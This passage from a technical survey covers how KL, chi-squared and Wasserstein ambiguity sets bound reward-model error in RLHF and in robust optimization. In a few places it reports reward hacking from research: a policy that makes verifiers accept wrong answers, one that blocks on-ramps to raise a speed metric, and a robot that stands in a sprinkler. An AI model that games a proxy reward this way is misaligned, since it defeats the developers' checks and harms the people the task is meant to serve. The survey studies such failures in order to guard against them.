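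$$\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_\beta(S)}.$$

For example, let p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, and suppose the developer stores 1,000 responses. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of them is correct. In that case, S covers at most about 4 percent of the optimum, because about 96 percent of the optimum's responses are correct. The shortfall is then at least 0.31, which is almost everything training could have gained. Shu and colleagues note that more passes over the same responses cannot reduce this shortfall.

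The theorem measures losses only against π_β, which has the same support as the reference policy. If a correct answer has zero probability under the reference policy, leaving it out of S adds nothing to the shortfall, although a developer might value it highly.

When correct answers are rare but possible, Shu and colleagues recommend sampling again from the trained policy and using it as the next reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(R/β) and rescales them, so t rounds give the same result as one round from the original reference with coefficient β/t. This can make rare correct answers common. But each round limits the divergence only from the latest reference, so the policy can gradually leave the ball in which the developer tested the reward model.

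*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of divergence penalties, one exploration bonus has the opposite of its intended effect, moving probability toward responses that the reference policy already samples often.

### Errors on rare but possible outputs

The proxy may be badly wrong about an output that is rare but possible, so staying within the support is not enough. Suppose the reference policy produces E with probability one in a million and all five responses have the same true reward. The table gives the KL-regularized optimum for several values of β.

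| β | Share of E | KL divergence | Mean error | Mean error if E has probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.170 | 0.169 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.154 | 0.254 | 0.179 |
| 0.4 | 14.9% | 1.66 | 0.901 | 0.185 |
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 12.2 | 4.55 | 0.196 |

As β falls from 0.5 to 0.3, E goes from a rare fault to the usual response, while the proxy reward improves throughout. Updating the reference has a similar effect. With β = 1, E makes up 1.5 percent of responses after two rounds and 66 percent after three.

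Moya and colleagues bound the change in the probability of a "hack", a wrong response that an automatic verifier accepts. If H is the set of hacks and K is the policy's KL divergence from its reference, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\left|\pi(H)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(H)\right|\le\sqrt{K/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats can therefore change the hack probability by at most 10 percentage points. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. It does not depend on how rare hacks are under the reference policy, so it is most useful for common faults. For a one-in-a-million fault and a divergence of 1.06 nats, this bound allows an increase of 73 percentage points, while the event bound from the previous section limits the fault's probability to 12.7 percent.

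The inequality limits the size of the change but not its direction. It guarantees a low hack probability only if that probability is already low under the reference policy. Moya and colleagues show that a KL penalty alone cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses, because the penalty contains no information about which accepted responses are correct.

One experiment demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The model first learned from examples, of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent were hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and the rest were responses that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the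 model's responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. If a policy already produces hacks 30 percent of the time, producing only hacks requires a divergence of just log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats.

Moya and colleagues then repeated the training with a correction based on audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2 percent of the trained model's responses were correct.

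### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient limits rare outputs more strictly than KL divergence does. It is the mean ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability, averaged over the policy's own responses:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=1+\chi^2(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

It equals 1 if the two policies agree and is infinite if π produces anything outside the support of π_ref. Let Δ be the absolute proxy error. Rewriting the mean of Δ under π as an average under the reference policy and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

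$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\Delta\right]\le\sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\Delta^2]}.$$

In the original example, the mean squared error under Q is 0.034. A policy that produces A to D equally often has a coefficient of 1.30, so the bound on its mean error is 0.21, and its actual mean error is 0.20. A policy that always produces D has a coefficient of 10, a bound of 0.58 and a mean error of 0.4.

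The same argument shows that an event with reference probability q has probability at most √(Cq) under π. If the coefficient C is 10, an output with a reference probability of one in a million can therefore make up at most about 0.3 percent of responses. The smallest KL ball that contains every policy with this coefficient has a radius of log 10, or 2.30 nats, and a policy in that ball can produce the same output in up to about 20 percent of responses.

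A limit on C also makes the certificate less sensitive to faults that testing missed. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 responses from the reference policy and finds no error above 0.4. The bound from the previous section limits the total probability of larger errors to 0.0003. If no error can exceed 5, they add at most 0.0003 × 25 = 0.0075 to the mean squared error. For a policy with C = 2, including them raises the certificate's bound only from 0.26 to 0.29.

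### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It raises no response's probability more than N-fold, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. If E has a reference probability of one in a million, best-of-N returns it about 0.8 percent of the time at N = 8,192 and 63 percent at N = 1,000,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the method's true reward falls short of that of any comparison policy. Let C* be the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, ε² the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy, and M the largest possible reward. If N is large enough relative to C*, the shortfall is at most a constant times

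$$\frac{M\,C^*\log(M/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a response that the proxy overrates. With the best choice of N, the shortfall scales as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-N cannot guarantee a better rate in general. The best rate any method could guarantee is ε√C*. Best-of-N gets close to it if the comparison policy's probability ratio is small for every response, not just on average.

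An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, approximately samples from the optimum under a chi-squared penalty. This optimum is the linear reweighting of the Pearson ball, with the proxy reward in place of the loss. The KL optimum uses an exponential factor, which can be far larger for a response with an extreme score. With a suitable penalty, InferenceTimePessimism achieves the rate ε√C*, and drawing more samples never takes its performance below the guaranteed level.

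Huang and colleagues tested both methods with the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics (GSM8K), parts of a knowledge test (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to ordinary sampling, with a budget of 8,192 responses per question. Each pair lists Best-of-N first and the chi-squared method second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
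|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2B | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3B | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The chi-squared method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many differences were within the margin of error. The setup also favoured the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best penalty coefficient but kept N fixed for Best-of-N. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where Best-of-N gave worse answers than ordinary sampling. Huang and colleagues suggest that differences may be larger when rewards distinguish more than right from wrong.

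### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan extend the chi-squared approach to policies that take many actions in sequence. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), they assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The distribution of these visits is the base policy's occupancy measure. Measuring the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy in standard deviations under that distribution, they prove

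$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees an improvement in true reward. The theorem requires the new policy's occupancy measure to be absolutely continuous with respect to the base policy's, so it gives no guarantee if the policy reaches a state that the base policy never visits.

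Comparing visits matters because small changes in individual actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments: the traffic simulation, a small gridworld, the insulin task, a pandemic simulation and a chatbot. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, which an unpenalized policy raised by blocking highway on-ramps. In the gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant appeared watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

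| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
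| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. Penalizing visits instead of actions made the largest difference in the glucose task, and the choice of divergence usually mattered less. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13, although chi-squared's results also varied less between runs. When the penalty compared only the states a policy visited, KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

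These figures are medians of five runs with the best coefficient that Laidlaw and colleagues tried for each penalty. Choosing that coefficient requires the true reward, which a developer normally cannot observe. It therefore also matters in practice that Laidlaw and colleagues found chi-squared and visit-based penalties tend to work over a wider range of coefficients.

### Pessimistic reward models

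A developer can also lower the scores of uncertain responses instead of restricting the policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such a correction from KL-based robust optimization. Its ambiguity set contains distributions over the possible reward of a response, and the pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde R=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-R/\beta}\right]\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

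where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the possible rewards. The approximation is exact if they follow a normal distribution.

Suppose four of five reward models give E a score of 5 and the fifth gives it 0. With β = 1 and equal weight on each model, the correction lowers E's score from the average of 4 to about 1.6. If all five give it 5, the score stays at 5 for every β. Nature can reweight only the reward values that at least one model assigns, so the correction cannot fix an error that all the models share.

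In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) use adversarial training instead. They fine-tune the reward model to predict human comparisons well while giving the best of 64 sampled responses a low score relative to a reference policy. They then optimize a policy on the new scores. The table compares policies trained to summarize text. The win rate is the percentage of summaries that a judge model preferred to human-written ones.

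| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence in nats | Win rate without penalty | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

The ordinary reward model failed without a KL penalty, while the pessimistic one did better without it. A policy can therefore move 114 nats from its reference and still perform well, and any KL ball small enough to be useful would have excluded that policy. However, the best result with the pessimistic model was only 0.6 points above the result with the ordinary model and a penalty. The advantage was larger on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the pessimistic model scored 98.3 and the ordinary one 91.8. The summarization experiments used models with about one billion parameters.

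The theoretical guarantee still requires the preference data to cover the policy being compared. Xu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, Best-of-N sampling on the pessimistic reward performs nearly as well as Best-of-N sampling on any other reward in the model class. The theorem does not apply to the policy at 114 nats, because they trained it with reinforcement learning.

The adversarial step also finds overrated responses by sampling. An output with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.006 percent chance of appearing among 64 samples, so the fine-tuning would rarely lower its score directly. Its score might still fall if the reward model represents it similarly to overrated responses that did appear.

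## Wasserstein balls: reaching unseen outputs by moving probability

A Wasserstein ball can contain policies that produce E, and how much probability it lets them put on E depends on how far E is from the outputs in the training data. Balls in total variation and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also contain such policies, but they treat all unseen outputs alike. To distinguish between them, a Wasserstein ball needs a ground metric, a distance d(z, z′) between any two single outcomes. The difference between the two numbers is an obvious choice for prices or waiting times, but choosing a distance for text is much harder.

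### Transport plans

A transport plan describes one way of turning Q into P. For every pair of outcomes, it gives the amount of probability γ(z, z′) that moves from z to z′, and γ(z, z) is the amount that stays at z. The amounts that start at z add up to its probability under Q, and the amounts that end at z′ add up to its probability under P. The Wasserstein distance of order p comes from the cheapest plan:

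$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\sum_{z,z'}\gamma(z,z')\,d(z,z')^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. The first-order distance (p = 1) is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel. Computer scientists call it the "earth mover's distance", as Gao and Kleywegt note. With finitely many outcomes, finding the optimal plan is the transportation problem of linear programming, which also describes shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost.

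In the running example, suppose that A, B, C and D are all at distance 2 from one another, and that E is at distance 2 from D and 4 from the other three. The first-order distances from Q are then as follows:

- A policy that always produces D has a distance of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
- A policy that always produces E has a distance of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8.
- A policy that produces E a tenth of the time, and otherwise matches Q, has a distance of 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.38.

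All three are finite, whereas the KL divergence is infinite for both policies that produce E.

Moving a share e of the probability over a distance d uses up e × d of a first-order ball's radius. A ball of radius r therefore allows a share of up to r/d to move, as long as Q has that much probability at the starting point. This share is positive for every finite d, so a first-order ball excludes no output at a finite distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which Q puts all its probability on 0. For every number ρ above r, the ball contains a distribution that gives ρ a probability of r/ρ and leaves the rest at 0.

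### The worst mean error

We find the worst case in the running example by comparing how much each move raises the mean error per unit of distance. The table also includes a second version of the example, in which E is 20 units from D and 22 from A, B and C.

| Move | Increase in error | Increase per unit of distance, E near | Increase per unit of distance, E far |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to E | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
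| A or C to E | 4.9 | 1.225 | 0.223 |
| B to E | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.218 |
| A or C to D | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In both versions, nature does best by moving probability from D to E. With a radius of 0.1 and E near, it can move 0.1/2 = 0.05 of the probability, so the worst mean error is 0.16 + 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.39. With E far, it can move only 0.005, and the worst mean error is about 0.183. Once D has no probability left, nature moves probability to E from A and C, and finally from B.

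| Radius | Worst mean error, E near | Worst mean error, E far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.390 | 0.183 |
| 0.2 | 0.620 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 1.600 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 2.825 | 0.620 |
| 3.8 | 5.000 | 1.021 |

When E is near, a ball of radius 0.38 contains the policy that produces E a tenth of the time. The bound at that radius is about 0.84, above the policy's mean error of 0.644. When E is far, the same policy is 2.18 from Q, so only a much larger ball contains it.

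Gao and Kleywegt point out that total variation is a special case of Wasserstein distance, in which any two different outcomes are at distance 1. The first-order Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 then gives the same worst mean error as the total variation ball, 0.65, because all unseen outputs are equally far from the seen ones.

### Higher orders and a cap on movement

In a ball of order p and radius r, the average of d^p is at most r^p, where d is the distance probability moves. So at most a share (r/d)^p of the probability can move a distance d. When d is larger than r, this share shrinks as p grows. In the limit of infinite order, a distribution belongs to the ball only if some plan moves no part of Q farther than r. The table compares the orders at a radius of 0.1.

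| Order | Largest share that can move a distance of 2 | Worst mean error, E near | Worst mean error, E far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.390 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.172 | 0.161 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

In the second-order ball with E far, the worst case puts no probability on E. Moving probability from A to D raises the error by 0.3 for a squared distance of 4, which is more error per unit of squared distance than moving it to E, which adds 4.6 for a squared distance of 400. The ball still contains distributions that put probability on E, but none of them is the worst case.

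An infinite-order ball of radius 0.1 contains only Q, because no two outputs are that close. At a radius of 2 with E near, nature can move the probability on A, B and C to D, and the probability on D to E, for a mean error of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.86. With E far, no distribution in the ball puts probability on E until the radius reaches 20. This type of ball suits adversarial attacks that can change every input slightly, such as small alterations that make a classifier mislabel an image.

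The same reasoning bounds the probability of any fault. If every training output is at least a distance δ from all outputs with the fault, then every distribution in a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius r gives the fault a probability of at most (r/δ)^p. The corresponding bound for a KL ball depends on the fault's probability under Q instead of δ.

The order p also has to match how quickly the loss can grow. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider a squared loss ρ² with all of Q at 0. In a first-order ball of radius r, ρ can have probability r/ρ. The mean loss is then rρ, which grows without limit as ρ increases, so the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. In a second-order ball, the probability is at most (r/ρ)² and the mean loss at most r². Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst case is infinite if the loss grows faster than d^p, and suggest choosing p to avoid this.

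Birghila and colleagues also studied how likely an extreme loss can become in a first-order Wasserstein ball of radius r. They measured the distance between two losses y and z as |y^s − z^s|, where s is at least 1. If the reference distribution has a power-law tail that falls faster than x^(−s), the largest probability of a loss above x is approximately r/x^s for large x, regardless of how fast the reference tail falls. With r = 0.1 and s = 1, the largest probability of a loss above 1,000 is about 0.01 percent, compared with at least 9.5 percent in a reverse KL ball of the same radius.

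### The dual formula as a price for distance

A Wasserstein ball usually contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one reduces to a search over a single number λ:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_p(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda r^p+\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\Big[\sup_{z}\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(Z,z)^p\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

If Q is the empirical distribution, the expectation on the right is an average over the N training examples. Each example contributes the largest value, over all outcomes, of the loss minus a penalty of λ per unit of d^p for moving the example to that outcome. Examples move far when λ is small and stay where they are when it is large. The term λr^p adds back the penalty for the movement that the radius allows.

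It is easy to see why the right-hand side is an upper bound. For any training outcome Z and any destination z′,

$$\ell(z')\le \sup_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(Z,z)^p\big)+\lambda\,d(Z,z')^p.$$

Averaging this inequality over the optimal transport plan from Q to P gives the mean loss under P on the left. On the right, the last term averages to at most λr^p, because P lies in the ball. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the two sides of the dual formula are equal at the best λ. Their proof allows any nominal distribution and very general outcome spaces. It requires only a mild continuity condition on the loss and a limit on its growth.

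In the running example with E near and r = 0.1, the best penalty per unit of distance is 2.3. Moving probability from D to E then gives 5 − 2 × 2.3 = 0.4, which equals the error at D. For every other output, staying gives a higher value than moving. The formula gives 2.3 × 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.39, as before.

The tie explains why the worst case moves only half of D's probability. Suppose the frequencies in Q come from ten observations, one of which is D. The worst case leaves the other nine where they are and splits the one at D equally between D and E. Gao and Kleywegt show that, more generally, if a worst-case distribution exists for N training examples, there is one in which at most one example is split between two points and each of the others goes to a single point. That distribution therefore has at most N + 1 points.

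A worst-case distribution does not always exist. Suppose all of Q is at 0, outcomes can be any non-negative number, and the loss is the amount by which an outcome exceeds some positive threshold a. A first-order ball of radius r allows probability ε to move from 0 to r/ε. For small ε, the mean loss is then r − εa, which approaches r as ε shrinks but never reaches it. The loss comes from ever rarer and more extreme outcomes, as in the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied for KL.

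Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the worst case can be found by solving a finite convex program, and in many practical cases a linear program, if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of a continuous outcome. A reward model for text does not have this form. The inner maximization would have to search over every possible response, and the loss contains the true reward, which is unobserved. A developer who wants a bound therefore needs a separate argument that the proxy error changes little between nearby responses.

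### Training error plus Lipschitz constant times radius

A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| is at most L × d(z, z′) for all outcomes. To see what this implies for the mean, take the cheapest first-order plan from Q to P:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\sum_{z,z'}\gamma(z,z')\big(\ell(z')-\ell(z)\big)\le L\sum_{z,z'}\gamma(z,z')\,d(z,z')\le Lr.$$

If Q is the empirical distribution, the mean loss under any P in the ball is therefore at most the training error plus L × r. The bound also holds for Wasserstein balls of higher order, because the distance between two distributions never decreases as the order rises.

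When E is near, the steepest change in error is between D and E, so L is 4.6/2 = 2.3. The bound at a radius of 0.1 is 0.16 + 0.23 = 0.39, which equals the exact worst case. But this value of L depends on the error of E, which nobody has measured. The bound is useful only if a developer has an independent reason to believe L is small. For example, if L were known to be 0.5, the error of E could not exceed 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4, even if nobody had tested E. If E were instead 20 from D and 22 from the others, the limit would be 10.4.

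The Lipschitz constant of the proxy error is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the proxy reward and the true reward. A developer can design the reward model so that its score changes slowly as the response changes. But the true reward depends on what makes a response good, and a single wrong digit or a missing "not" can change it abruptly.

Gao and Kleywegt show that if the loss can jump by up to M in addition to changing at rate L, the first-order bound becomes the training error plus L × r + M. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with outcomes between 0 and 1, all of Q at 0, and a loss of 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else. Moving the probability even slightly raises the loss to 1, so the worst case is 1 at every positive radius. The lookup table that had a worst-case loss of zero in every KL ball has the same kind of loss, so on continuous outcomes its worst-case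 loss is the largest possible in every Wasserstein ball of positive radius.

The Lipschitz bound is exact when the loss is linear in the outcome and the outcomes are unrestricted. Minimizing the worst case is then the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the model's weights, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

### Two images at different distances

Gao and Kleywegt compare the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance on photographs. Each pixel has a grey level from 0 to 255, and they treat the histogram of these levels as a probability distribution. A decision-maker has only a low-contrast copy of an image, in which dark pixels are lighter and light pixels darker. The histogram of this copy is Q. The comparison also includes a "pathological" image, which is too dark to show much detail.

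| Image | KL divergence from the copy | First-order Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| True image | 5.05 | 30.7 |
| Pathological image | 2.33 | 84.0 |

Any KL ball that contains the true image also contains the pathological one, so a decision that guards against every distribution in the ball may be far too cautious. A Wasserstein ball with a radius between 30.7 and 84.0 contains the true image and excludes the pathological one.

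Both KL divergences are finite, so support mismatch does not explain this result. The KL divergence compares the two histograms one grey level at a time, without accounting for level 10 being closer to level 12 than to level 200. The Wasserstein distance suits this example because a loss of contrast shifts each level by a moderate amount. If the camera had produced a photographic negative instead, many dark pixels would have become light, and the true image could have been far from the copy in Wasserstein distance.

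### How large the radius must be

According to Kuhn and colleagues, early work on balls around a reference distribution assumed finitely many outcomes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn were among those who used transport distances to extend this work to continuous outcomes. A Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution contains continuous distributions, which a KL ball around it does not, and a large enough Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with high probability.

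Suppose the outcomes are vectors with m components, and the true distribution has a light tail, in the sense that the average of exp(‖Z‖^a) is finite for some a greater than 1. Let Q be the empirical distribution of N independent observations. For any radius r of at most 1, and for every m except 2, where the formula is slightly different,

$$\Pr\big(W_1(P_{\text{true}},Q)\ge r\big)\le c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,N\,r^{\max(m,2)}\big),$$

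where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the tail and the dimension. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for r gives

$$r_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}.$$

When N is large enough that this radius is at most 1, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. When it does, the worst-case mean loss over the ball is at least the true mean loss for every decision at once, including the one the optimization selects.

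The weakness is that the radius shrinks slowly when the dimension m is high. For m of 3 or more, halving the radius takes 2^m times as many observations, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Liu and colleagues report that if the true distribution has a density, its average distance from the empirical distribution shrinks no faster than N^(−1/m), so a better proof cannot remove this dependence. With a million observations, N^(−1/m) is 0.01 in three dimensions, 0.25 in ten and 0.87 in a hundred. In high dimensions, even a very large sample leaves most new outcomes far from their nearest neighbour in the data.

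Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe this radius as too conservative in practice. The formula has loose constants and does not depend on the observed values. The worst-case value can also exceed the true mean when the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap, which estimate performance by repeatedly splitting or resampling the data.

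Later results, which Liu and colleagues review, don't require the ball to contain the true distribution. They only require the worst-case value to exceed the true mean loss for the decisions under consideration. For a single fixed decision, the average loss on the sample differs from the true mean by an amount of order 1/√N in any dimension. Since the worst case adds roughly L × r to the sample average, a radius of order 1/√N can be enough to cover this error. Halving the radius then takes only four times as many observations. However, these results generally need limits on the complexity of the set of possible losses.

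All these guarantees assume that future outcomes come from the same source as the sample, which is not true for an optimized policy π. By the triangle inequality,

$$W_1(\pi,Q)\le W_1(\pi,P_{\text{source}})+W_1(P_{\text{source}},Q).$$

More data reduces the second term but not the first, which measures how far optimization has moved the policy from the source. A radius that covers only sampling error may therefore leave the policy outside the ball.

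A developer could instead estimate the left-hand side directly, by sampling responses from the policy and finding the plan that moves probability from the labelled examples to those samples over the shortest average distance. This estimate is too high on average because W₁ is convex in its first argument. In high dimensions, the estimated distance would be large even for a policy that matches the source exactly, since ordinary new responses are also far from the labelled ones. The bound L × r can then be too large to be useful for any policy.

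### Moving first and then reweighting

Wasserstein distance increases with changes in the frequency of familiar outcomes as well as with the addition of new ones. In the running example, always producing the familiar response D gives a first-order distance of 1.8, while moving 0.05 of the probability from D to the unseen response E gives a distance of only 0.1 when E is near. Several ambiguity sets therefore allow both moving probability and reweighting it.

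The smoothed f-divergences of Liu and colleagues apply the two steps in order. Nature first moves the empirical distribution Q to some Q′ within a Wasserstein distance of ε, and then chooses a P whose divergence from Q′ is at most r:

$$D^{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\inf\{D_f(P,Q'):W_1(Q',Q)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The main example uses reverse KL, which admits unseen outputs even without smoothing. With r = 0.1, a movement allowance of ε = 0.1 raises the largest possible share of E from about 9.5 percent to about 21 percent when E is near and 11 percent when E is far. The second step amplifies any probability that the first step places on E, and E's distance does little to limit its share because the reverse KL step ignores distance.

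The gain is a statistical guarantee for continuous outcomes, which the reverse KL ball lacks. For a version based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which is at most ε if all but a share ε of the probability can move a distance of at most ε, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{some decision's true mean loss exceeds its bound})\le\left(\frac{8}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C(\varepsilon/2)}e^{-rN}.$$

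Here C(ε/2) is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the space of outcomes, which must be closed and bounded. The result holds for any number of decisions and for losses of any complexity, as long as the losses meet a weak continuity condition. As ε shrinks to zero, no closed, convex ambiguity set with the same rate of failure is smaller.

The dimension now affects the bound through the covering number. For outcomes between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, 20 balls are enough to cover the range. With 1,000 observations, a radius of about 0.091 keeps the probability of failure below 5 percent. A three-dimensional cube with the same side length needs at least 15,000 balls, and the same radius would require more than 700,000 observations to keep the probability of failure below 5 percent.

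If the second step uses KL instead of reverse KL, the order of the steps matters. Moving 5 percent of the probability to E and then reweighting within a KL ball of radius 0.1 can raise E to about 17 percent. If the reweighting comes first, E has no probability to increase, so the later move can raise it to at most 5 percent.

### One budget for both changes

Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, put movement and reweighting under a single budget. Each training example starts with a weight of 1. Nature can move it from z to z′ and change its weight to w, at a cost of

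$$\theta_1\,w\,d(z,z')+\theta_2\,(w\log w-w+1).$$

The average weight must stay at 1, and the average cost can be at most r. The positive constants θ₁ and θ₂, which satisfy 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ = 1, set how much movement and reweighting add to the cost. If θ₁ is infinite, probability can't move and the set is a KL ball. If θ₂ is infinite, probability can't be reweighted and the set is a Wasserstein ball. For every finite θ₁, the set contains distributions that produce unseen outputs at a finite distance.

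The dual formula for the worst case combines those of the two balls:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\lambda\theta_2\log\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\lambda\theta_1 d(Z,z)\}}{\lambda\theta_2}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

Nature moves each example to the point where the loss minus the movement penalty is highest, and then reweights the examples exponentially by that value. In the running example with θ₁ = θ₂ = 2 and r = 0.1, the worst mean error is about 0.277 when E is near, and E has a probability of about 2.5 percent. When E is far, the worst mean error falls to about 0.191 and the worst-case distribution doesn't produce E at all, because raising the probability of D increases the error with a smaller penalty. Distance therefore has more influence here than in the smoothed reverse KL set.

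Blanchet and colleagues show that the worst case can be found by solving a convex program of finite size, for the same broad class of losses that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn considered. They illustrate this with a linear classifier trained on 32 points in the plane, allowing the points' positions and weights to change but not their labels. As the radius grew from 0 to 0.5, the worst-case distribution moved more points across the decision boundary and gave more weight to those farthest on the wrong side.

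### Sinkhorn sets

A Sinkhorn set adds a KL penalty to the transport plan itself. It uses a reference distribution η over possible outcomes, which can differ from Q. In the form that Blanchet and colleagues give, the discrepancy between P and Q is

$$\inf_{\gamma}\left\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(Z,Z')]+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma,\;Q\otimes\eta)\right\},$$

where γ ranges over transport plans from Q to P, and Q ⊗ η is the distribution in which the starting point follows Q and the destination independently follows η. P must be absolutely continuous with respect to η, so the set admits an unseen output only if η gives it positive probability.

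If Q is the set of labelled examples and η is a language model with a full softmax, then η gives every finite text a positive probability. When E is near the data, a policy that always produces it has a discrepancy of 3.8 + ε log(1/η(E)). If η gives E a probability of one in a million and ε is 0.1, this is about 5.2. The discrepancy rises with E's distance from the data and with its rarity under η.

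Blanchet and colleagues derive an equivalent form of the set that is easier to picture. It replaces each training example with a cloud of outcomes, in which the probability of z is proportional to η(z) × exp(−d/ε), where d is the distance from z to the example. The set contains every distribution that can be made by reweighting the outcomes within each cloud, subject to a limit on the average KL divergence. If η has a density, so does every distribution in the set. The worst case is therefore spread over a continuum of outcomes, whereas in an ordinary Wasserstein ball it can be concentrated on N + 1 points, where N is the number of training examples. The set is empty if the radius is below a certain minimum.

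### Different distances in different regions

The amount of data often varies across the outcome space. *A Gauge Set Framework for Flexible Robustness Design* (Wei, Yu and Zhang, 2025) considers a planner who has to place an emergency response centre in a city where some districts have long records of past incidents and others have very few. The planner uses a Wasserstein distance that varies by district to account for the uneven data, and an f-divergence to allow for changes in how often incidents occur.

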